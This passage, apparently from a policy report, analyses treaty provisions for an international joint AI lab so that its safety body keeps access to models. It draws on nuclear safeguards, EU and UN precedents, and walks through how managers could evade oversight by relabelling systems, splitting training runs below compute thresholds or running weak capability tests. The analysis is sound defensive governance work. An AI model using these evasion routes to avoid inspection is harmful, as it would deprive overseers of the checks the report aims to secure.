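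Arbitration is more private, and the parties can choose people who understand the subject. But a panel formed only after a dispute begins may start work too late. Under the IAEA's model agreement, each side has thirty days to name an arbitrator, and the two arbitrators then have another thirty to choose a third. A party can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to fill a seat only after the deadline for filling it has passed. Two months can pass before the panel reads any documents, and in that time the joint lab can start and finish two training runs.

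The lab could avoid this delay by appointing its arbitrators on the day it opens. A standing panel might have five members with security clearance, three of whom would hear each dispute. Each member should serve a single long term, so that none has to please the Council to be reappointed. Neither management nor the safety body should choose a majority of the panel.

| Interpreter | Speed | Independence | Secret material |
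|---|---|---|---|
| Council | Days if a majority agrees, otherwise no limit | Weak, since its members pay for the delays | Good, though twelve governments learn the details |
| Lab's legal counsel | Days in principle; the US opinion took fourteen months | Weak, since counsel works for the Director-General | Good |
| Arbitrators chosen for one dispute | Months | Good if neither side controls the third seat | Each new arbitrator needs clearance |
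| International Court of Justice, advisory opinion | More than a year in the shipping case | Strong | Poor |
| Existing standing court | Three and a half years in the OLAF case | Strong | Workable with special procedures |
| Lab's own standing panel | Days or weeks if the treaty sets a deadline | Good with single terms and mixed appointments | Good, since clearance comes first |

A standing panel costs money even in years when nobody complains. Annual retainers of €100,000 for each of the five members would total €500,000, which a lab that costs €30 million a day spends in about 24 minutes. A more serious drawback is that members who meet the same managers every year may become too comfortable with them.

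The panel will also make mistakes, and the one-way rule makes an overly broad reading of the access clause harder to correct than an overly narrow one. Seven Council members can restore access by regulation if the panel reads the clause too narrowly, but correcting a reading that is too broad requires all twelve to agree on an amendment. Governments would therefore be right to want experienced judges on the panel.

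### How tolerated refusals change a right

Even an independent panel will look beyond the words of the treaty. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to start from the ordinary meaning of the terms in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Under paragraph 3(b), they must also take account of later practice in applying the treaty, if that practice establishes that the parties agree on what the treaty means.

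The way a treaty is applied can depart far from its wording. The UN Charter requires the Security Council's decisions on matters of substance to have the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members. On a literal reading, an abstention by one of them would defeat a resolution. But for decades the Council has adopted resolutions despite such abstentions, and the International Court of Justice upheld this practice in 1971, noting that the UN's members had generally accepted it.

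In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted a series of conclusions on how practice affects the interpretation of treaties. A party's silence may count as acceptance of a practice when the circumstances call for a reaction. An organisation's own practice may also contribute to the interpretation of its founding treaty. However, the commission presumes that states applying a treaty mean to interpret it rather than amend it, and it found no general recognition that practice alone can amend a treaty.

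Suppose the treaty lets the safety body question "staff". During the lab's first year, managers refuse to let its examiners question a contractor's engineers. The safety body has other work and wants to keep relations friendly, so it doesn't press the matter that year or in the next four. In the sixth year, a contractor's engineer restarts a training run in a suspicious way. When the safety body brings a case, the Director-General can show the panel five years in which everyone behaved as if "staff" meant only employees.

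The safety body's silence would not decide the case, because the body is not a party to the treaty and under Article 31 only the twelve states' agreement counts. But if those states knew about the refusals and did nothing, management would have a respectable argument, and the lab's own practice would strengthen it.

The IAEA has handled this part of its dispute with Iran well. Its officials and Board have said every year that modified Code 3.1 binds Iran. IAEA (2025) cites a resolution from June 2024, seventeen years after Iran first suspended the rule, in which the Board called it "a legal obligation for Iran". Iran still did not provide the design information, but it can hardly claim that anyone agreed with its reading.

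A joint lab's treaty should make such protests automatic. Managers who refuse, delay or limit a request should have to record this within a day, naming the rule they are relying on and the official responsible. The safety body would receive each record and could object in a sentence, and all twelve members would receive the records every quarter. Officials may be less willing to refuse if they have to sign their names, and the panel would have a reliable account of what happened.

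Engineers will resent the paperwork this duty creates, and spies could use the register of refused requests to learn what the examiners suspect. The duty could also backfire, because once all twelve governments have received the list, any that don't complain will look more as if they have accepted the refusals. The treaty therefore needs a provision that neither a refusal nor a failure to challenge one may count as evidence of what the access right means.

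### Who can bring a case

The safety body has to be able to start the proceedings itself. OLAF won in 2003 because the Commission sued the bank. The OLAF regulation gave the office's director an express right to sue only the Commission, and only when the Commission threatened his independence. If the Commission had chosen to keep good relations with the bank instead of suing, OLAF's exclusion might have stood.

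The European Parliament faced the same problem in *Parliament v Council*. After the Chernobyl disaster, the Council of the EU adopted a regulation on radioactive contamination in food. Parliament wanted the regulation annulled, arguing that the Council had used the wrong treaty article, one that gave Parliament less influence. But the treaties did not list Parliament among the institutions that could bring such a case, and in 1988 the European Court of Justice had refused to add it, partly because the Commission could defend Parliament's rights. In this dispute, however, the Commission itself had proposed the article Parliament objected to.

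In May 1990 the court changed its position and let Parliament sue to protect its own powers. The judges acknowledged that the treaties did not provide for this, but thought the balance between the institutions mattered more. Parliament lost the case the following year because the court found that the Council had chosen the right treaty article. The member states later wrote Parliament's limited right to sue into the treaty.

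A joint lab should not rely on its arbitrators to be so bold. A panel created by twelve governments might well decide that it has only the jurisdiction they gave it. The treaty should expressly give the safety body the right to bring a case in its own name against the Council or the Director-General, with lawyers it chooses and instructs. Each member state should have the same right, in case the head of the safety body is too timid or too close to management to complain.

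Two rules could help keep a quarrelsome safety body from bringing a case every week. The panel could dismiss weak claims on paper within a day or two, and the treaty could follow the European court in limiting the body to claims about its own powers, which would exclude disputes over matters such as salaries. EU institutions have sued each other for decades, though some governments will still dislike the idea of one part of an organisation suing another.

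### Access before the ruling

A right to sue is of little use if the training run ends before the ruling. The treaty should give the panel a deadline, perhaps ten days from the complaint, with written reasons to follow. A hurried ruling is more likely to be wrong, but ten days is enough to decide whether "test" includes retraining. It would also leave fifteen days of a twenty-five-day run if the complaint were filed at the start.

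The treaty also has to settle whether examiners have access to the checkpoint during those ten days. If management can keep it locked until the panel rules, management benefits from prolonging the argument. Giving examiners access in the meantime is usually better for a safety body, because management then has the stronger interest in a quick ruling. The serious objection is that examiners can't unlearn a secret if the panel later decides they had no right to see it.

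However, a wrongful refusal can be just as permanent. By the time the panel rules, engineers may have deleted the checkpoint, finished the run or deployed the model. The choice depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do. Let *q* be the chance that the safety body is right about its access, *R* the harm from wrongly refusing it, and *A* the harm from wrongly granting it. Interim access is better when *q* × *R* > (1 − *q*) × *A*, or equivalently when *q* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

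If a wrongful refusal would do three times as much harm as wrongful access, examiners should be given access whenever they have more than a 25 per cent chance of being right about the clause. If wrongful access would do five times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, they would need more than an 83 per cent chance. The first ratio probably applies to most training logs and internal test results, which hundreds of engineers may already see. The second might apply to a new training method that one government regards as a vital secret, if the examiners include another government's citizens.

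The lab can reduce the harm from wrongful access without refusing access. While the dispute lasts, examiners could work only in a secure room, take no copies out, and tell no national government what they have found unless they see an immediate danger. If they lose the dispute, they would destroy their notes. The European Court of Justice relied on a similar point in the OLAF case, observing that professional secrecy bound the investigators too. Examiners would still remember what they saw, but the lab runs the same risk whenever an engineer resigns.

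In the rare case where a secret justifies more caution, the Director-General could ask one member of the panel to order that the material stay closed until the ruling. The arbitrator would answer within 48 hours. In return, the lab would have to preserve a sealed copy of everything in dispute and suspend the training run concerned, or the use of the model if training is over. The order would delay the safety body's access, but no evidence would be lost and the model could do no damage while the panel deliberated.

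The suspension would be expensive, so management would have a good reason to ask for secrecy only when the secret is worth the delay. But a safety body could abuse the rule by making doubtful requests for the most sensitive material, forcing management to choose between disclosure and a halt. The arbitrator should therefore be able to lift the suspension and keep the material closed if the request seems to have no reasonable connection with safety.

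## Preventing loss of access through reclassification

A standing panel can rule only on disputes that someone brings to it, and the safety body can bring one only if it knows the lab has withheld something. Reclassification may prevent it from finding out. If the treaty lets examiners test any "model" and a manager registers a new system as an internal tool, the system never appears on the list from which examiners choose, so nobody has to refuse a request to test it.

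### Five routes

Relabelling a system is the easiest way to put it beyond examiners' reach. Suppose the lab trains an AI agent to write the lab's training code and never intends to release the agent. If a programme head calls it a research prototype, examiners whose right covers "models under development for deployment" never test it. Yet the agent can edit the code that trains its successors, so it may deserve more attention than a chatbot the lab plans to sell.

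A manager can also change what counts as a training run. The lab might spend two months on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and call it fine-tuning, a term many people associate with brief adjustments. Or it might split one large run into several smaller ones, each too small to trigger the access right.

Raising the secrecy grade of information can block access to it even if everyone agrees that the right of access applies. Say the lab tests whether a model can hack real software, and the Director-General grades the results "top secret" because they describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet. That may well be the correct grade. But if no examiner has clearance for it, the safety body loses access to the test results it most needs.

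A safety body can also lose access to people when their employer changes. If a lab transfers the six engineers who design its training rewards to an outside firm, a right to question "staff" may no longer cover them, even if they keep the same desks and do the same work. Their notes may also end up on the firm's servers, which the body may have no right to search.

Lastly, a member state might lend a lab its national supercomputer for the final stage of training. The lab sends a checkpoint there and gets a finished model back. Examiners can study both the checkpoint and the finished model, but they have no right to enter the building where a dangerous ability may have first appeared.

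The Director-General could relabel a system, rename a run or raise a secrecy grade with a directive. Moving staff requires a contract and money, which leave records. Moving work requires a government willing to host it, and the lab may be unable to retrieve the weights if that government keeps them.

Well-run laboratories do all these things for ordinary reasons. A ban on reclassifying "in order to avoid inspection" would achieve little, because the safety body would have to prove a manager's motive. The treaty should instead apply the same test as for rule changes, which depends only on what examiners can still obtain.

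### Submarine fuel and paragraph 14

Nuclear safeguards rules allow a version of the last route. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model agreement, a state without nuclear weapons puts all its peaceful nuclear material under safeguards. Paragraph 14 lets the state remove some of that material from safeguards for a military use it has not promised to avoid, such as fuelling a submarine.

A state that wants to suspend safeguards on nuclear material for a military activity must tell the IAEA, show that the activity breaks no earlier undertaking, and promise not to make weapons from the material while safeguards are suspended. The two sides then agree an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, how long or in what circumstances safeguards will not apply. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the material's total quantity and composition, and safeguards resume as soon as the material returns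 to peaceful use. The IAEA must agree promptly. It can negotiate the timetable and the reporting, but not whether the military activity justifies the suspension, because its agreement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

By November 2026 no country had concluded such an arrangement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Three were in talks:

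- Australia plans to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines with British and American help under a 2021 pact called AUKUS. The Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, in *Agenda item 11* (2026), told the IAEA's Board in June that discussions were continuing, including on how to account for material at the new facilities. Meanwhile inspectors were still visiting relevant locations and taking environmental samples.
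- Brazil told the Agency in December 2021 that it wanted to begin talks, as the IAEA's *Propulsión nuclear naval* (2024) records. Its safeguards agreement has a similar provision, Article 13, which refers to "special procedures". Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026) reports that Brazil fears inspections could reveal sensitive details. There is probably little urgency, since Petrov (2026), in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*, puts the first submarine 13 years behind schedule.
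- South Korea held its first technical consultation with the IAEA on 8 October 2026. It plans to use uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent.

Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, calls paragraph 14 a loophole. In *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2025), he argues that inspectors would lose their continuous knowledge of where the material is, making it easier for a state to divert some. Critics quoted in an IAEA circular add that Australia would receive weapon-grade uranium. Britain replies in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) that the drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty foresaw naval propulsion, and that Australia's arrangement will let the IAEA keep meeting its technical objectives. No state has used the provision yet, so neither side can cite a submarine programme that inspectors followed successfully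 or lost track of.

The states also disagree about who should approve an arrangement. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that China wants the Board and all member states to decide how the IAEA monitors South Korea's fuel, while the United States says the Agency already has authority to negotiate this. A joint lab's treaty should name the body that approves an exclusion, so that members settle the question before a state asks for one.

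The talks show one source of leverage. A South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington would not supply nuclear material if the consultations with the IAEA went badly. A joint lab would have similar leverage whenever a member state wanted a copy of a model's weights for national use. The founding treaty could forbid the lab from sending the weights until that state had accepted examiners at the receiving site.

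Copying makes the problem harder for AI than for uranium. The IAEA can compare the quantity of fuel that left with the quantity that came back. A national facility that returns a model may still have another copy, and examiners can't tell from the returned file what the facility did with that copy. A promise to resume safeguards when the material comes back is therefore less useful in a joint lab, and the access right has to apply to every copy, wherever it is.

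### A narrow exclusion and a broad court ruling

Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty also excludes defence material from inspection, but only while it is being specially processed for defence use or after it has been placed in a military establishment under an operational plan. Otherwise, inspectors may not discriminate according to the material's intended use. A defence ministry therefore cannot remove uranium from inspection merely by announcing that it will need the uranium one day.

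That is a good example for a joint lab to follow, because examiners can check where something is and what people are doing to it more easily than they can check an intention. A similar clause might exclude a member state's classified data while the lab is adapting a model to it, but not the general-purpose model the lab started from.

The European Court of Justice held in *Commission v United Kingdom* (2005), case C-61/03, that the Euratom Treaty does not cover military uses of nuclear energy at all. Article 84 might also suggest the opposite, since there would be little need to exclude some military activities if the rest of the treaty covered none. The case arose because the European Commission wanted information about the disposal of radioactive waste from Jason, a naval training reactor in Greenwich that Britain was dismantling. One of the court's reasons was that the treaty had no general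 procedure for protecting states' defence interests, which implied that its drafters had not meant to regulate military activities.

So judges found a much larger exclusion than the carefully limited one in the text. A joint lab's treaty should state that its listed exclusions are the only ones and that the access right applies to defence work. It should also include a procedure for protecting defence secrets, because without one, people could infer that the treaty does not cover defence work.

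### Carve-outs in the MIRI draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues closes several of these routes through its definitions. A "training run" includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other process that optimises a model's parameters. Renaming a run as fine-tuning would subject it to a lower limit, because the draft allows 10²³ operations for training an existing model further, a tenth of the limit for a new one. Developers also can't reduce their count by using a less precise number format, since the draft counts the total number of operations or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

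The articles on chips are stricter still. Article V forbids states from splitting up or reassigning a group of chips so that it no longer meets the definition of one that needs monitoring. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the technical body has arranged certification of their destruction. A joint lab could adopt the same rule for models it claims to have retired.

Article IV.4 lets the technical body create exemptions for medical technology, driverless cars, safety evaluations and anything else the Director-General considers safe. Any member of the Executive Council can veto an exemption. Exempt activities may include large runs that would otherwise be banned, under the technical body's oversight, while medium-sized runs may be presumed approved. The article sets no end date for exemptions and doesn't require reasons for granting them. A developer who trained a deliberately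 deceptive model to study deception could honestly call the work a safety evaluation, although the model might be more dangerous than an ordinary one.

The exemption power is less alarming in the draft, where the Director-General heads the inspectors, than it would be in a joint lab, where the Director-General heads the management. If a drafter copied Article IV.4 for a joint lab without replacing the title "Director-General", management would decide which of its own activities are safe, and each exemption would stand unless a Council member objected in time.

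Article VII.5 lets the technical body use different methods to monitor chips at sites that are sensitive for national security, with more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect militaries and intelligence agencies to resist any monitoring of their data centres, and they acknowledge that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair. A state can ask for less intrusive inspection, but the same article requires the chips' owner to switch them off and let inspectors verify that they stay off if the technical body cannot get enough assurance that they are not doing prohibited work.

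### One run split into three

A drafter can define what the access right covers by the amount of computation, by what a model can do, or by including everything the lab runs except listed exemptions. Suppose the right covers training runs of at least 10²⁶ operations, and the lab plans a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶. A manager divides it into three consecutive runs of 4 × 10²⁵, each below the threshold. Each later run continues from the previous run's last checkpoint, so the finished model is much the same as a single run would have produced.

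| Definition | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Compute threshold, with each run counted alone | Nothing |
| Compute threshold, with all training of one model added up | The second half of the third run |
| Capability test | The model, once a test reveals the ability |
| Everything the lab runs unless exempted | All three runs from the start |

Adding up the runs helps, but examiners would still arrive late. The total is 8 × 10²⁵ operations after two runs and reaches the 10²⁶ threshold only halfway through the third, when the lab has done five-sixths of the training. On 100,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that Scher and colleagues rate at 989 trillion operations a second each, the whole job would take about 28 days at half the maximum speed, leaving examiners less than five days. The threshold would work better if it also counted the lab's planned training.

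A manager could evade that rule too. Engineers can combine three separately trained models by averaging their weights, which takes very little computation, or train a fourth model on answers from the other three. The count would therefore have to include every model that contributed to the final one. This becomes difficult because developers routinely train new models on text generated by older ones.

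The definitions in the MIRI draft leave a similar gap, because they don't specify whether successive runs on one model count together. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10²³ operations and then train it further in five runs of 9 × 10²² each. The total would be 1.35 × 10²⁴, over the draft's main limit of 10²⁴, although each run would be under its own limit. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve every run, so they would probably notice. But to refuse, they would have to rely on their discretion or argue that the series was a single run.

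In principle, a capability test is the best of the three definitions, since the safety body cares about what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would also prefer limits based on capabilities, but they chose computation because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A capability test also makes access rights circular, because examiners would have to test the model to find out whether they may test it. If management runs the first test instead, it can use weak prompts or too little computing time and report in good faith that the model falls below the threshold.

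### Covering everything by default

The last definition avoids these problems because the manager gains nothing by splitting the run. It also fits the joint lab better than it would fit a whole country. Scher and colleagues need thresholds so that their treaty doesn't apply to every hobbyist with a graphics card, but the joint lab is a single organisation that already records what its computers do.

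American law has long used the same approach to protect secrets. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Scher and colleagues quote, restricted all data on making atomic weapons except what a commission decided could safely be published, so nobody had to classify each document first.

A busy lab runs thousands of small experiments a week, but the safety body wouldn't have to examine them all. Coverage gives examiners the right to look, and they would use it selectively. The lab could still exempt small runs to save paperwork, as long as it limited their total.

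INFCIRC/153 has a useful precedent. A state can ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts of nuclear material from safeguards, but the limits apply to the country's total. For plutonium and enriched uranium together, the maximum is one kilogram, with uranium counted at a fraction of its weight that depends on its enrichment. If the state wants to process or store exempt material together with safeguarded material, the agreement provides for reapplying safeguards to the exempt material.

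A joint lab might exempt runs below 10²³ operations, up to a total of 10²⁵ operations a year. To hide the run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, a manager would have to split it into more than 1,200 pieces, and about a hundred of them would use up the annual allowance. If engineers merged an exempt model into a covered one, the exempt model and its records would also become covered.

Larger exemptions should require the safety body's written agreement and should expire, perhaps after a year. Expiry protects the safety body's access because access resumes unless the exemption is renewed, whereas an end date on the right of access itself would put that access at risk. To renew an exemption, management would have to show again that the category is harmless and that nobody has moved more serious work into it. If the safety body refused an obviously harmless exemption, the standing panel could settle the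 matter.

Examiners also need a right to inspect a system to check its classification. When management says that a system is a billing program, examiners should be able to see enough to confirm this, such as the size of the file, the computing jobs that produced it and what the system does when they run it. If the claim is true, the check may take an hour. Without this right, the safety body would have to accept the label until it had proof that the label was wrong, and that proof would be in the system it could not inspect.

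The IAEA's inspectors calculate how much nuclear material is unaccounted for in each area over a given period, and the safety body's examiners could do the same with computation to decide where to look. In 30 days, the 100,000 chips in the example can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations at half speed. If the lab's declared work for the month adds up to 5 × 10²⁵ and the chips were busy throughout, examiners should ask about the rest. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as poor record-keeping or chips that ran more slowly than expected. The MIRI draft would also let inspectors rerun declared work to check that the declaration was accurate.

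This accounting covers only the lab's own computers, so moving people or work elsewhere needs separate rules. The lab should be allowed to hire a contractor only if the contract gives examiners the same access to the contractor's relevant employees and records as they have inside the lab. It should be allowed to use a national computing centre only after the host government has made a binding agreement to give the safety body access there.

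### Secret work and cleared examiners

Some exclusions have good reasons. Suppose a member state's navy adapts one of the lab's models to interpret sonar recordings. The recordings would show foreign examiners how well the navy can hear submarines, and the examiners don't need to know this to judge whether the model is dangerous. Few people should see test results that describe unrepaired flaws in a power grid, since each additional reader might leak them.

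These reasons justify limits on who may see the material, where they may see it and whether they may take copies. They don't justify hiding the project's existence or the amount of computation it uses from the safety body, or exempting the model from tests for dangerous abilities. Under a similar arrangement in INFCIRC/153, a state can ask the IAEA to examine sensitive design information on the state's premises instead of taking it away, provided that the information remains available for further examination.

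The safety body therefore needs some examiners cleared for every secrecy grade in the lab before secret work begins. The treaty could provide that a new grade does not restrict the safety body's access until at least two of its examiners hold the clearance. Management could still protect a document with a higher grade, but those examiners would be able to read it. The drawback is that the rest of the safety body would have to trust their judgement, because colleagues could no longer check the evidence behind a warning.

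Cleared examiners could put their own questions to the sonar model in a secure room at the naval base without seeing the recordings. This would reveal less than full access, but some risk would remain because models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. It is also a weaker test than retraining a copy, which the navy might accept too if the copy never left the base and the examiners deleted it afterwards.

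A government might still refuse to give any foreigner access to the adapted model. The lab should then withhold its weights, and the navy would have to build a system with its own resources. The lab could lose a member as a result, and the navy's own system might receive no independent inspection. But if the lab handed over the weights anyway, the other eleven governments could ask for the same exception, and each could move the lab's most capable model somewhere the safety body has no access.

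## Preventing loss of access through procedural rules and budgets

Even if the lab exempts nothing from the safety body's access, the Council can still regulate how examiners use that access. It might require a programme head to approve a form for each checkpoint. The treaty would still entitle examiners to test every model, but the programme head could prevent a test by not signing the form. A budget cut can have the same effect, since examiners can't test models without computers.

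### Rules that slow examiners down

Requiring prior approval gives the approver a veto over each request. A notice period gives managers time to fix or hide problems, or to finish a training run before anyone looks at it. If examiners have to justify a request, they may have to reveal a suspicion to the people they suspect, and management can keep asking for better reasons.

A cap on inspections forces examiners to ration them. A lab that starts a new twenty-five-day run as soon as the last one ends completes at least fourteen a year. If each inspection covers one run, a limit of twelve would leave two or more unexamined. The Council can also reroute questions, for example by sending all those about hacking abilities to the lab's security office first. If only the safety body's head may sign requests, the Council can block them without anyone refusing one by leaving that post vacant.

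Most of these rules also have legitimate uses. Engineers need some notice to free a machine for a test, and a sentence about the test's purpose helps them find the right file. A treaty that banned all procedural rules would be disruptive, so the drafter needs a way to tell acceptable rules from unacceptable ones.

### The World Bank's Inspection Panel

The World Bank's Inspection Panel investigates complaints from people who say a Bank-financed project has harmed them. The Bank's executive directors, who represent its member governments, created the Panel by a resolution of 22 September 1993 (World Bank Inspection Panel, *IPN Operating Procedures*, 2022). Because the Panel is not written into the Bank's founding treaty, the directors can change its terms themselves.

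From the start, the resolution required the directors' approval before the Panel could investigate. The Panel reviews a complaint and management's response, then recommends to the directors whether to investigate. Although the directors are not the managers whose work the Panel examines, they approve the projects, and some of them represent borrowing governments.

After a review in 1996, the directors let the Panel make a preliminary assessment of the alleged damage before recommending a full investigation. After a second review in 1999, they restricted these assessments and in return pledged to approve the Panel's investigations, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Board approves Inspection Panel changes* (1999). Directors from richer countries wanted the Panel to hold the Bank's staff to account, while those from developing countries thought it infringed their sovereignty. The compromise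 disappointed campaigners, but it may have been fair, because a preliminary assessment matters less if a full investigation is sure to follow. Still, the directors took a power from the Panel within three years of granting it, and they did not need a treaty amendment to do so.

In 2020 the directors combined the old rules in a new resolution (World Bank, 2020) and gave the Panel more to do. The Panel can now check whether managers have carried out the remedies they promised, but only "when approved by the Board", as the World Bank Inspection Panel announced. In January 2025 the directors reorganised the system again, so that the Panel and a separate dispute resolution service each reported to them independently (World Bank Inspection Panel, *2025 IPN Operating Procedures*, 2025).

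That arrangement had been in place for about seventeen months when the directors voted, on 8 June 2026, to merge both services with the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), which handles complaints about the Bank's private-sector arms. The World Bank (2026) says that the new body will report directly to the directors, independently of management, and that a principle of "non-regression" will guide its rules. Those rules had not been written when the directors voted, and the three bodies keep their own rules in the meantime.

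Dustin Schäfer of Urgewald, a German campaign group, complains in Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) that the Bank published its task force's final report only after the vote, and that the staff of the three bodies had too small a role in the process. The Bank cites more than a year of deliberation and several public consultations. A week after the vote, Accountability Counsel's *45 Civil Society Organizations Call on the World Bank Group to Commit* (2026) asked for a participatory and transparent process for choosing the new body's head. The CAO's policy has long required civil society representatives on its selection committee.

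It is too early to say whether the merger will weaken the Panel, but the outcome will probably depend on small rules. Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve Under an Integration* compares the two bodies' existing rules. The Panel accepts complaints before the directors approve a project and until fifteen months after it closes, which is more generous than the CAO's policy. The CAO, however, has a strong mandate to monitor what happens afterwards. If the merged body combined the CAO's filing deadlines with the Panel's weaker monitoring, complainants would be worse off on both counts, even though each rule would have a precedent in one of the old bodies.

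A joint lab's treaty should let the safety body open an inspection on its own authority. If the Council held that power, even a friendly Council could delegate it to the safety body's examiners and later withdraw it.

### Missing papers at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund's Independent Evaluation Office had trouble getting a complete record of the Fund's loans to Greece, Ireland and Portugal during the euro-area crisis, even though it met very little formal obstruction. Takagi (2016) acknowledges in *The IMF and the Crises in Greece, Ireland, and Portugal* that IMF staff gave the evaluators a large volume of internal documents. But staff had prepared many papers outside the regular channels and sometimes kept them in personal files. On some sensitive matters nobody could find any written record. Other papers arrived only after the Managing Director intervened. The evaluators could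 not say they had seen everything relevant, and sometimes they could not determine who had made a decision.

According to *Summary of Views of a High-Level Advisory Panel* (Boorman, 2016), staff released the late papers in two batches: documents on informal board meetings in late April 2016, and papers on the Fund's contingency planning in late May and early June, after the evaluators had sent them a draft of the report. Outside advisers who discussed an earlier draft asked who had the authority to withhold documents.

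The office's terms of reference added to the uncertainty by requiring evaluators to avoid "interfering with operational activities, including current programs". Several executive directors and senior officials argued that this ruled out a study of Greece's first loan programme, since a second was still running. In 2002, however, the board had strongly supported an evaluation of a Brazilian programme still under way. The evaluators followed the majority view and went ahead with the Greek study, but without knowing how much cooperation to expect.

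Takagi also blames the lack of a clear protocol governing how evaluators and staff deal with each other. The two sides had begun to draft one by the time the evaluation came out. A lack of procedure can therefore block access too, so a joint lab needs rules on who must answer a request and by when. Its staff should also have to use the lab's own systems to record decisions about training, because an examiner can't demand a message that exists only on an engineer's private phone without knowing about it.

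### A test for procedural rules

A procedural rule may regulate how access happens but may not make access depend on the consent of those inspected. In a joint lab, "those inspected" should include the Director-General, everyone who takes instructions from the Director-General, and the Council, which pays for the training runs and wants them finished.

A drafter can test a procedural rule by imagining that the manager who receives a request never replies. If examiners still get the file at a fixed hour, the rule only regulates how they get it. If they have to wait for the manager, access depends on the manager's consent, even if the rule calls the reply an "acknowledgement".

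| Rule | Acceptable version | Unacceptable version |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Examiners register a request and the system opens the file | A manager has to release the file |
| Notice | A few hours to free a machine | A period that management can extend |
| Justification | Examiners name the model and the type of test | Management decides whether the reason is good enough |
| Limit on numbers | A queue for tests that need a lot of computing time | A yearly cap, after which examiners need permission |
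| Rerouting | Another office receives a copy of the request | Examiners wait for the other office's answer |
| Vacant post | A deputy acts with full powers | Only an appointed head can sign requests |

A rule that guarantees access can pass the test and still set the date of access after the training run has ended. The treaty therefore also needs a maximum delay, such as 24 hours for a stored checkpoint and no delay for training logs. This limit has to cover the whole procedure. If it applied to each office separately, five offices could take a day each and delay access by five days without breaking the limit.

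As an exception, the lab should be allowed to postpone a visit because of a real physical hazard, such as electrical repairs in a server hall, if it preserves the material and gives examiners remote access where possible. The safety body could refer any rule that fails the test to the standing panel.

The rules need a deadline for filling vacancies, because a request alone may achieve little. In December 2008 the UN's member states expressed concern about vacancies among the investigators in its Office of Internal Oversight Services, asked the Secretary-General to fill the posts as a priority, and repeated that managers should not deliberately keep posts empty (UN General Assembly, *Report of the Office of Internal Oversight Services on its activities*, 2009). The following March, The Washington Times (2009), citing an internal audit, reported that about 80 of the office's jobs, a quarter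 of the total, were still vacant and that the investigators had no permanent director.

In a joint lab, a deputy should take over on the day the head leaves. If the Council hasn't chosen a successor within, say, ninety days, the standing panel could appoint one from a published shortlist. The old head shouldn't stay until a successor arrives, even though that would be simpler, because a Council that liked a compliant head could then keep that person for years by doing nothing.

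### The end of the UN's Procurement Task Force

The UN created a Procurement Task Force in January 2006 to investigate corruption in its purchasing, after an inquiry into the oil-for-food programme for Iraq had exposed serious problems. The task force had between 10 and 18 investigators. By mid-2008 they had taken on 437 cases, completed 222, and reported more than twenty significant schemes affecting contracts worth over $630 million (United Nations, 2008). They could clearly identify $25 million in losses, and the UN's outside auditors said the work had not exposed widespread corruption.

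The Task Force's main difficulty was that its investigators never knew how long they would have jobs. The size of the budget mattered less, since the auditors described the funding as moderate and the Task Force didn't spend all of it. In findings published by the United Nations, the auditors said that rapid turnover had harmed the continuity of some of the work. The first mandate ran for six months. A later extension came out of last-minute bargaining over the whole UN budget in December 2007, according to *UN fraud team wins a year's reprieve*. By then several investigators had left.

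Funding ended on 31 December 2008. The General Assembly believed that an ad hoc body could not sustain such work, and the Secretary-General planned to move the remaining cases to the oversight office's Investigations Division. That division inherited 175 procurement cases in addition to several hundred of its own, while the office was short of a quarter of its staff. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, says that Russia tried to get the Assembly to bar any staff from transferring with the cases. The United States, European countries and Japan blocked this, but Russia still opposed hiring the former investigators, so the division risked receiving the cases without the people who understood them.

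The critics had some good arguments. Singapore had supported the Task Force at first, but came to see it as having "little legislative mandate and even less accountability". A group of developing countries complained that staff under investigation were not always told whether they faced an audit, an investigation or disciplinary proceedings. Moving the work to a permanent office was a reasonable response to these criticisms, but that office also needed secure funding. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, had already warned that the UN's funding arrangements limited the oversight office's independence and its ability to audit high-risk areas.

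### Investigators the UN could not afford to hire

An approved budget doesn't help if member states don't pay their contributions. The UN finished 2025 with a record $1.6 billion in unpaid contributions, mainly because the United States withheld its dues, while China paid very late, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026). Many of the teams that investigate atrocities reported having only 40 to 60 per cent of their budgeted staff.

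The newest inquiries suffered most, because they still had to recruit. The UN's Human Rights Council set one up in February 2025 to investigate abuses in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. That December, Al-Nashif (2025) told member states in *Organizational session for the 20th cycle of the Human Rights Council* that the UN was still advertising all the inquiry's staff posts as unfunded. The inquiry hired its first team members in June 2026, sixteen months after its creation.

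Another inquiry, on Israel and the Palestinian territories, had to submit two reports to the Human Rights Council, one on arms transfers to Israel and one on Israeli settlers. In August 2025 its head wrote that the inquiry could not hire staff and would be unable to produce either report (Al-Monitor, 2025). The mandates for both reports then expired, according to *UN financial crisis*, a record kept by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a campaign group in Geneva.

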